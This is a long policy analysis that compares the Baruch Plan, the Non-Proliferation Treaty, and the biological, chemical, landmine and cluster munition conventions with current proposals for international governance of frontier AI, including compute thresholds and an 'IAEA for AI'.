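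Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had more than enough causes of failure, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. The order of steps is enough to explain why Moscow refused this offer. Stalin was committed to a bomb, so he would probably have refused a fairer offer too, but this is less certain because nobody made him one. The American refusal of Gromyko's plan is also poor evidence of whether a fairer deal was possible, because historians think that plan was largely propaganda. Because only one side had bombs, it is hard to devise a sequence of steps that would have protected both. Zaidi and Dafoe list a rough balance of power, in conventional as well as atomic arms, among the few changes that might have made agreement possible.

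### An international authority for AI

Current proposals range from a complete monopoly to a shared laboratory, and they differ in what they would ask of whoever is ahead.

Hatz describes a 2024 proposal that revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for advanced AI. Its proponents acknowledge how much sovereignty states would have to surrender. If only the international authority could build frontier models, the leading developers and their host countries would give up their lead. If they handed over their models at the outset, they would be as exposed as the United States would have been under Gromyko's plan. If they waited until the authority was working, their rivals would have to open their data centres and stop their projects while the leaders stayed ahead, much as Baruch asked of the Soviet Union.

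The guarantee would also be weaker for AI than for atomic energy in 1946. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants would need about twelve months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, which would have given other countries time to react. A government that seized a data centre and obtained the weights of a finished model could start using it almost at once. The last step of the American plan also has no good equivalent, since nobody can prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

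It is also unclear what the authority should own. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that no narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. Defenders of an authority could reply that it need only own the largest training runs. That is a clearer line than denaturing was, but the authority would have to redraw it often as training became cheaper. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that the governance of genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but widely accessible.

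Less ambitious proposals avoid some of these problems by requiring less of those in the lead. An international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would need no guarantee if companies could continue their own projects, but it would not end the race between them. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an oversight body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would keep their lead and accept inspection. The consultants of 1946 thought a similar arrangement could not work between rivals.

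"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, would have a group of states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Members would keep their lead, while outsiders would have to join on the members' terms or lose much of their chance of catching up. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage.

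*Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, blames the failure of 1946 on states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and describes giving up such power in arms control as largely symbolic. But the United States would have given up real power in 1946, because the bomb was its main counter to the much larger Soviet army.

Agreement may be easier today in one respect. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, whereas a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not. If the leading countries are close together, each has less to give up, and they could exchange concessions in small steps. But the value of a lead in AI may never level off. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious point beyond which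 further gains add little.

### The short life of a crisis

Proposals this drastic seldom become official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe identify two conditions that help: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense that international politics is in crisis. Both were present in 1945. World War II had just ended, governments were already founding new international bodies, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for its control. Even officials who thought mainly in terms of national power supported international control, though some did so because the idea was popular and they hoped to blame Moscow if it failed.

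The opportunity lasted less than a year. Hardly anyone could work on a plan before Hiroshima because the bomb was secret, and the consultants finished theirs seven months afterwards. By then newspapers had reported Soviet atomic spying and the Soviet Union had missed its deadline for leaving Iran. When Baruch spoke in June, the administration was already losing hope of an agreement. Advocates of an AI authority may likewise start too late if they wait for a disaster before settling the order of steps.

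A crisis can also make force more acceptable. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot urged the United States to threaten atomic attacks on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

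## How does the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divide states, and has its bargain held?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while its other parties promise not to acquire them. The Baruch Plan would have taken the atomic bomb away from every country. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, came into force in 1970, and now has 191 parties.

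### What the two groups promised

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), divides the parties into nuclear-weapon states and all others. A nuclear-weapon state is one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Because the date is fixed, India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

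Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear country make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may have.

Article III requires the non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation. No party may sell nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear country unless the material will be under safeguards.

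In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits countries that have the technology to help others. Article V promised non-nuclear countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excluded research costs. At the time, engineers hoped to use such explosions for large excavations. The nuclear powers were to keep control of the explosives, and no country ever received the service.

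Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament. It sets no deadline, and governments can negotiate in good faith for decades without reaching an agreement.

Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years. Amendments are difficult because Article VIII lets any of the five nuclear-weapon states block one.

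The right to civilian nuclear technology and the right to withdraw from the treaty together create a loophole. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" by building plants able to make bomb material, then withdraw and quickly produce weapons. The warning appears in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents.

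### Why countries without the bomb signed

The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had no separate article on disarmament. Mexico and other non-nuclear countries pressed for one. According to memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, American negotiators were receptive because they knew these countries feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status".

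Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the treaty as an offer from the nuclear powers to everyone else. Suppose a bomb would give a country influence over its rival worth *z*, and would cost *c* to build. The nuclear powers offer a reward *a* for joining and threaten a penalty *d* for staying out. The country joins if

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

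The reward and the avoided penalty must together be worth at least as much as the net gain from building a bomb.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bomb costs 20 and the treaty's reward and penalty are together worth 10. A country that values the bomb at 25 will join, because it gives up a net gain of only 5. A country in a sharper rivalry that values the bomb at 50 gives up 30, so it needs another 20 to join. The nuclear powers can provide that through a private deal, such as a promise of defence. They could instead write terms worth 30 into the treaty, but most members would then receive far more than they needed. If a country values the bomb at 90, the nuclear powers may do better to leave it out of the treaty and punish it.

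Verdier finds all three groups in the historical record. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours, wanted fuel for research reactors and ratified quickly. Sweden could have built a bomb, but its prime minister told the United States in 1963 that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired one. A treaty that bound West Germany therefore gave Sweden much of what it wanted.

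The United States also protected its allies, and sometimes threatened them. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off fuel for a reactor and promised to maintain its military presence. According to an American government text published by the National Security Archive, confidence in mutual-defence treaties was "a vital factor" when allies considered the NPT. *The Smiling Buddha effect* reports that Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified only after India's 1974 test led the United States and Canada to press them harder.

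India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, saw China on one side and Pakistan on the other and wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA tries to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb in time for other governments to react. A country reports its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find. They count and measure items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They also have to allow for dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection.

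The IAEA measures success against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of the isotope U-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors need to notice a loss sooner if the material would take less work to turn into bomb parts.

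| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

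The detection goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary. The agency may relax them for a country it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear activities. For metal, the goal is longer than the time needed to convert it into bomb parts, so a country that had prepared everything else in advance could have the parts ready before the next inspection, though it would still have to assemble the bomb.

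These thresholds also reflect the agency's budget. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The agency is already short of money, and adopting the lower figure would require it to inspect about twice as often.

Under a basic safeguards agreement, inspectors check only what a country declares. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq, Romania and North Korea had hidden nuclear work from it. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that agree to it. About 140 have done so.

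The five nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they select, and Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that these five powers may withdraw material from safeguards. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks only specified items.

### The record since 1968

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the five that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

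Kennedy's figure is a poor measure of the treaty's success. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, explains in Asterisk magazine that forecasters of the time thought the barriers were mainly technical, so they expected countries that could build a bomb to do so. Most of those countries chose not to. The forecasters misjudged what governments wanted, and they would have been wrong to some extent even without the treaty.

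A better sign is that no country has succeeded in making nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. North Korea, the only country to withdraw, secretly extracted plutonium while it was a member and tested its first bomb after leaving in 2003, much as the State Department analyst had feared.

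On 11 May 1995, after the treaty's initial 25-year term, the parties extended it indefinitely. *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), a discussion published by the scholarly network H-Diplo, points to American coercion at the conference that made this decision. The extension made the nonproliferation promise permanent, while the disarmament promise still had no deadline. Non-nuclear countries could no longer make renewal depend on progress toward disarmament.

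They had reason to want that leverage. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended, two decades after promising to negotiate an end to the arms race. The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of these weapons, but the last treaty capping their long-range forces, New START, expired in 2026.

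### The 2026 review conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the conference in New York, which closed on 22 May, was the third in a row to end without one. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

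The immediate cause of the 2026 review conference's failure to reach consensus was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president concluded that there was no consensus and never put the document forward. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a smaller decision on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

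The five nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The last version no longer included a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, or the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. Delegates also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The United States tried to delete a passage supporting the treaty that bans nuclear tests, but the other countries saved it.

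The conference's failure did political damage but left members' legal duties in force, and a successful conference would not have changed those duties either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the senior UN disarmament official, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they could not neglect their own side of the bargain and count on others to keep theirs. No country has yet left the treaty over disarmament, which suggests that most members still value their neighbours' restraint more than they resent the five. The next review conference is in 2031.

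### How much was the treaty's own doing?

Countries choose whether to join the treaty, so comparing members with outsiders can mislead about its effect. Some members never wanted a bomb and would not have built one without the treaty. Others wanted one and gave it up under pressure, or joined under one government and regretted it under the next. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that these cases look identical in the data, because every government has an incentive to say it never wanted a bomb. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

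The most careful of these studies, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, matched members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times a member's 1.14 percent chance. Hidden differences in what governments wanted could explain some of that gap, but according to CSIS, they would have to be very large to reverse the result.

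Norway and Sweden show why the treaty's effects are hard to separate from those of alliances. Norway, protected by NATO, ruled out nuclear weapons in the 1950s, well before the treaty existed. Sweden had no such protection and kept a weapons programme until 1972. The treaty probably mattered more to Sweden, whose decision depended on what other countries did.

Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up their nuclear programmes. In an earlier article on the treaty, Coe and Vaynman argue that such pressure and the treaty depended on each other. In their account, the superpowers could coerce a few countries only because most complied voluntarily.

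Cost alone explains less about which countries built the bomb. Pakistan and North Korea built it despite being poor, while rich countries such as Japan and Sweden did not. Cost was more likely to deter countries that had little use for the weapon, and an alliance or a neighbour's promise not to build one made it less useful still. The treaty probably made the most difference for countries that would forgo the bomb if their neighbours did, because safeguards let them check that their neighbours were complying.

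### An IAEA for AI

In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, returned to an idea he and his colleagues had raised in 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal as an "IAEA for AI", a US-led international forum that would certify countries. The forum would use access to models and markets as leverage, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body.

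An AI agency alone would reproduce only part of the nuclear arrangement. The IAEA can inspect only what countries have agreed to open, and most have opened their nuclear industries because the NPT requires it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) therefore proposes both an agency and a treaty, built on control of compute. Governments would require risk assessments, advance approval and reports on how data centres are used, and the agency would monitor and harmonise these national rules.

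The agency would also need something to count. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Robichaud is more doubtful, because inspectors know which nuclear activities are dangerous, but there is no agreement on which AI activities are.

An amount of compute is the obvious counterpart to a significant quantity. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has barely changed in decades, but an agency would have to lower a compute threshold every year as training an equally capable model took less compute.

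### Access in return for restraint

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security set out a fuller bargain in *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, a 2023 CyberScoop article. Authorities would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models and monitor who trains the most capable models. Countries that accepted this would get easier access to these models for peaceful purposes such as scientific research. They would use the models through a host, which could refuse help with biological weapons.

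O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" has a similar structure but would require more of the leading countries. Its members would regulate their own frontier developers, whereas the NPT puts no outside check on the five nuclear-weapon states' weapons programmes. Hatz explains that O'Keefe modelled the proposal on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

| NPT article | AI equivalent | Fit |
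|---|---|---|
| I: holders do not pass on the weapon | Holders keep the weights of their most capable models secret | Partial: companies have the weights, and one leak can give them to everyone |
| II: others do not acquire it | Other countries train no model above a set level | Weak: the rule would cover a commercial product, and the level would keep changing |
| III: inspectors account for material | Inspectors count chips and visit large data centres | Partial: they cannot count copies of weights |
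| III: suppliers sell only under safeguards | Suppliers sell chips only to monitored data centres | Good while few countries make the chips |
| IV: help with peaceful use | Hosted access to models | Partial: the host can withdraw it |
| V: benefits of explosions without the device | Hosted access to models too dangerous to hand over | Close in form, but countries never used Article V |
| VI: holders negotiate disarmament | None: Chips for Peace would regulate the holders' models but let them keep them | No equivalent |
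| IX: a test before 1967 defines a holder | None: AI improves gradually, with no event like a first explosion | No equivalent |
| X: a party may leave on three months' notice | A member leaves and loses hosted access and new chips | Partial: it keeps the chips and weights it has |

Article VIII of the NPT lets any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states block an amendment. That matters little for a rule about nuclear explosions. The same clause would be risky in an AI treaty, because a leading country could veto any update to the compute threshold.

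Verdier's inequality helps show whether the trade is attractive. The reward in Scharre's plan is only the hosted model's advantage over whatever a country can get without promising anything. That advantage may be small for some purposes, because open-weight models have recently been a few months behind in Britain's tests of hacking ability. Robichaud also doubts the reward, because countries need help to build a nuclear industry, whereas companies already want to sell them AI. But the gain from refusing could be large, because a country that trains its own frontier models gets both a military tool and an industry.

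The reward may also be unreliable. A reactor keeps running for some time after its supplier and owner fall out, but a host can cut off access to a model immediately. Anthropic did so after the June 2026 licensing order, even for users in friendly countries. A government that had given up its own frontier developers in return for access would be very vulnerable to such cutoffs.

Robert Trager, a political scientist quoted by CyberScoop, knows of no case in which major powers agreed to limit a technology that they thought was very important to their security and had no military substitute for. The NPT fits this pattern because it let the major powers keep their own nuclear weapons. This suggests that a similar bargain on AI could restrain smaller countries before it restrained the United States or China.

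### Would the club fix inequality in place?

Hatz reports the charge that an AI club of technologically advanced states would create or worsen global inequality. Critics make the same charge against the nuclear regime, and the NPT's history supports it. The treaty's main drafters, the United States and the Soviet Union, chose a cut-off date for nuclear-weapon status that was later than their own first tests. All five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have kept their weapons, and in 2026 they were still removing disarmament commitments from drafts. An AI club could do more harm. Most countries that gave up the bomb had little use for it, but countries that gave up frontier AI might lose a share of the world's most valuable industry and would depend on foreign hosts for science, medicine and defence.

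Defenders can reply that inequality already exists, since a few companies in two countries build nearly all the leading models and nobody else has any claim on them without a treaty. Altman presents his plan partly as a way to spread the benefits, writing that everyone on Earth "should benefit from this technology", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A club could also admit any country that meets its safety standards, whereas the NPT's fixed date closes its group of nuclear-weapon states to newcomers. Smaller countries also have their own reasons to want limits, as Sweden did, if they fear what a neighbour might do with a dangerous model.

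The reply has merit, but it depends on terms that the holders would have little reason to keep once others had complied. An American-led forum that decides who qualifies could be as exclusive as the NPT's cutoff date. The bargain would be fairer if the holders accepted the same inspections as everyone else, guaranteed members a set amount of access, and agreed to a fixed term. Non-nuclear countries gave up their best means of pressure when they agreed to make the NPT permanent in 1995. If an AI treaty lapsed unless its members renewed it, the holders would need the other members' consent at each renewal.

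## What have bans that bind everyone achieved?

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons bind the great powers to the same prohibition as everyone else. Nearly every country has joined both. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, so comparing the two gives some evidence of what inspection adds to a ban.

### Biological weapons: a promise without inspectors

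The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, restricts the purposes for which members may hold dangerous germs rather than banning the germs outright, because doctors and vaccine makers need them. Members may hold microbes and toxins only of types and in quantities that they can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording also covers organisms that nobody had engineered in 1972, so technical progress has not made it obsolete. But it also means that whether a given sample is legal can depend on what its owner intends to do with it.

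UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 parties to the treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can consult that member or ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's permanent members can veto the request. In 2022, Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of violating the treaty and asked for an investigation, which the Council voted down.

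The Soviet Union broke the convention from the beginning. In November 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, finds that Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a new programme of their own around genetic engineering. Soviet biology lagged behind the West's, and some scientists stressed military uses to bring the new techniques into the country. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, many of them under a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat.

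Foreign governments learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. They had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and nobody had the right to go in and check. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later Russian officials have denied it.

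Secrecy may have misled Moscow too. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a long history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, recounts that in the late 1960s American agencies fed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American programme. Soviet officials may therefore have believed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a sham. Inspections of American laboratories might have corrected that belief, though Zilinskas and Leitenberg could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

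From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations on demand. Its supporters wanted any government considering a secret programme to doubt that it could hide one, though they did not expect to catch every violation. In *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, Pearson, Dando and Sims count more than 50 of about 55 negotiating states as ready in July 2001 to decide on the basis of the chairman's text. The United States then rejected the text, and the talks collapsed.

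The American negotiator argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk without improving verification. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that he thought inspectors had "almost no chance" of finding anything useful at a guilty site. The same visit could expose secrets and miss a violation, because biology is so hard to inspect. But Elisa Harris, who had coordinated the policy under President Clinton, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Other observers think the talks would have stalled anyway, because some countries were holding out for looser export controls.

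Verification of the Biological Weapons Convention is on the agenda again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after its August session, a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference. Its members still disagreed about when states may refuse to transfer biological materials and expertise.

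### Chemical weapons: lists, inspectors and destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans chemicals according to their intended purpose. Its drafters added three lists of specific chemicals, called schedules, to give inspectors something definite to check.

| List | What is on it | Example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and ingredients with almost no other use | Sarin | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
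| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some legitimate uses | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and of mustard gas | For most, a plant declares from one tonne a year and faces inspection from ten |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in the First World War | A plant declares from 30 tonnes a year and faces inspection from 200 |
| No schedule | Every other toxic chemical | Chlorine | Legal unless somebody makes, keeps or uses it as a weapon |

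Members send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On routine visits, its inspectors check declarations against the plants and their records. A member that suspects hidden work can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, but it may cover unrelated equipment and papers. A three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop an abusive request.

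No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that the accused state would request one in return, or that inspectors would find nothing and appear to clear a guilty state.

Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, totalling about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, and OPCW inspectors verified the work. The convention was only partly responsible, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of old American stocks in 1985. But the army planned at the time to replace them with newer weapons, which the convention ruled out.

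Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had continued to attack with sarin and chlorine. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the other members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. Heavier penalties required action by the Security Council, where Russia protected its ally.

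Destroying declared stocks also leaves small undeclared ones, and a few grams for an assassination are much easier to hide than an army's supply. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the next year somebody used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in England. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain sanctioned seven scientists and two laboratories in July over that attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia denies involvement. In 2019 members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, their first change to the lists.

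### Treaties written by the willing

Campaigners against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons pursued bans without waiting for the great powers. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations agreement that works by consensus, settled for weak limits on mines. Canada then invited every willing government to sign a complete ban in Ottawa by the end of 1997. A coalition of charities, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lobbied governments and joined the talks, and 122 states signed.

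Norway and its partners took the same approach to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. Wan and colleagues identify four features of this Oslo Process, which began in 2007. Governments had to commit to the goal before negotiations started, so nobody could join in order to dispute it. The process had a two-year deadline, and its rules allowed voting, so no single country had a veto. Campaign groups took part alongside the diplomats. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the convention without a vote, although the possibility of one gave reluctant governments a reason to compromise.

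The negotiators of the Convention on Cluster Munitions also had to decide what counted as a cluster munition. The convention exempts a weapon with fewer than ten bomblets, provided that each weighs more than four kilograms, can find a single target, and will destroy or disable itself if it fails to explode. An official can apply that test to a weapon in a warehouse.

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons used similar methods. Many were non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had tired of waiting for its five nuclear-armed members to disarm. In 2017, 122 states voted for the new treaty. No country with nuclear weapons took part in the talks, and none has given up a warhead because of the treaty.

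The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of all three treaties. Defenders of the treaties reply that a ban can still make a weapon disreputable and so change what countries that haven't joined do, and they have some evidence. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped production in 2016, citing the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved, and the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Members of the landmine treaty destroyed more than 55 million stored mines.

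The war in Ukraine has tested this stigma severely. Russia and Ukraine have both openly used cluster munitions. The United States gave Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. All five fear an attack by Russia, which never joined. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Ukraine cannot legally leave while it is at war, so it announced it was suspending its obligations.

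About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty, but the five that left had some of the strongest military reasons to want mines. Stigma appears to restrain governments when a weapon is merely convenient, but much less when they think their survival depends on it.

### Bans made before armies depend on a weapon

In 1995 CCW members banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. China had begun offering one for sale, and the United States cancelled a programme of its own as the talks ended. The protocol has no inspectors, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined, and no army is known to have used such lasers on any scale. The ban covers only a weapon that offered few advantages over a rifle, and armies kept their laser rangefinders and their lasers for shooting down aircraft.

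An early ban does not last if the weapon becomes valuable. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons. By the time they discussed renewing it in 1907, powered aircraft had flown, and several great powers refused.

In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) call for restraint on AI before armies and nuclear planners come to rely on it. They concede that AI fits badly with treaties that cover objects states can count, so they propose a standing forum where AI companies, governments and weapons experts would agree on limits before companies release dangerous capabilities. A first conference at Asilomar, California, in April 2026 led to seven non-binding principles. One is that people must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second conference will follow in April 2027.

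The organisers chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. Those biologists concentrated on laboratory safety, while Soviet scientists were already working in secret to turn the same techniques into weapons. A forum of cooperative companies could set useful standards for its own members but would have no way to discover a government's hidden project.

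In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect any agreement to favour cheats. They argue that American courts would enforce it against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. The Soviet germ programme shows that one-sided cheating can happen on a huge scale. The programme did the United States little strategic harm, however, because Nixon had already judged that the country could do without biological weapons. A secret lead in AI could be worth far more to the cheat, which strengthens Dodge and Hochberg's case.

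Dodge and Hochberg also call it a category error to treat a general-purpose technology like AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. (They say Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips and other inputs without negotiating.

### What would an AI ban prohibit?

**Autonomous weapons.** On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instructed a group of experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Under the consensus rule,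 their opposition was enough to prevent a mandate for a treaty. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners count 98 states that support one or are open to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The United Nations describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Read broadly, this definition covers ship defences that have fired automatically at incoming missiles for decades, while on a narrower reading, whether a weapon counts as autonomous may depend on a software setting that inspectors cannot see. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to define. It would also resemble the landmine treaty, since a mine explodes without anyone deciding to attack that particular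 victim.

Wan and colleagues recommend an Oslo-style treaty among willing states. The 98 states would be more than enough to begin one, though it would leave out the armies furthest ahead. Judging by cluster munitions, the treaty could discourage manufacturers and exporters in peacetime but would probably do much less in a war for survival.

**Superintelligence.** Campaigners also want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. No example exists yet, so a treaty has to ban earlier steps toward it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence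 by other routes.

This combination resembles the chemical convention, which pairs a broad prohibition with lists that inspectors can use. But the OPCW's members went 22 years without changing their lists, whereas a limit on compute would need frequent revision. Research is even harder to define, because the same experiment may improve both a harmless product and a dangerous one.

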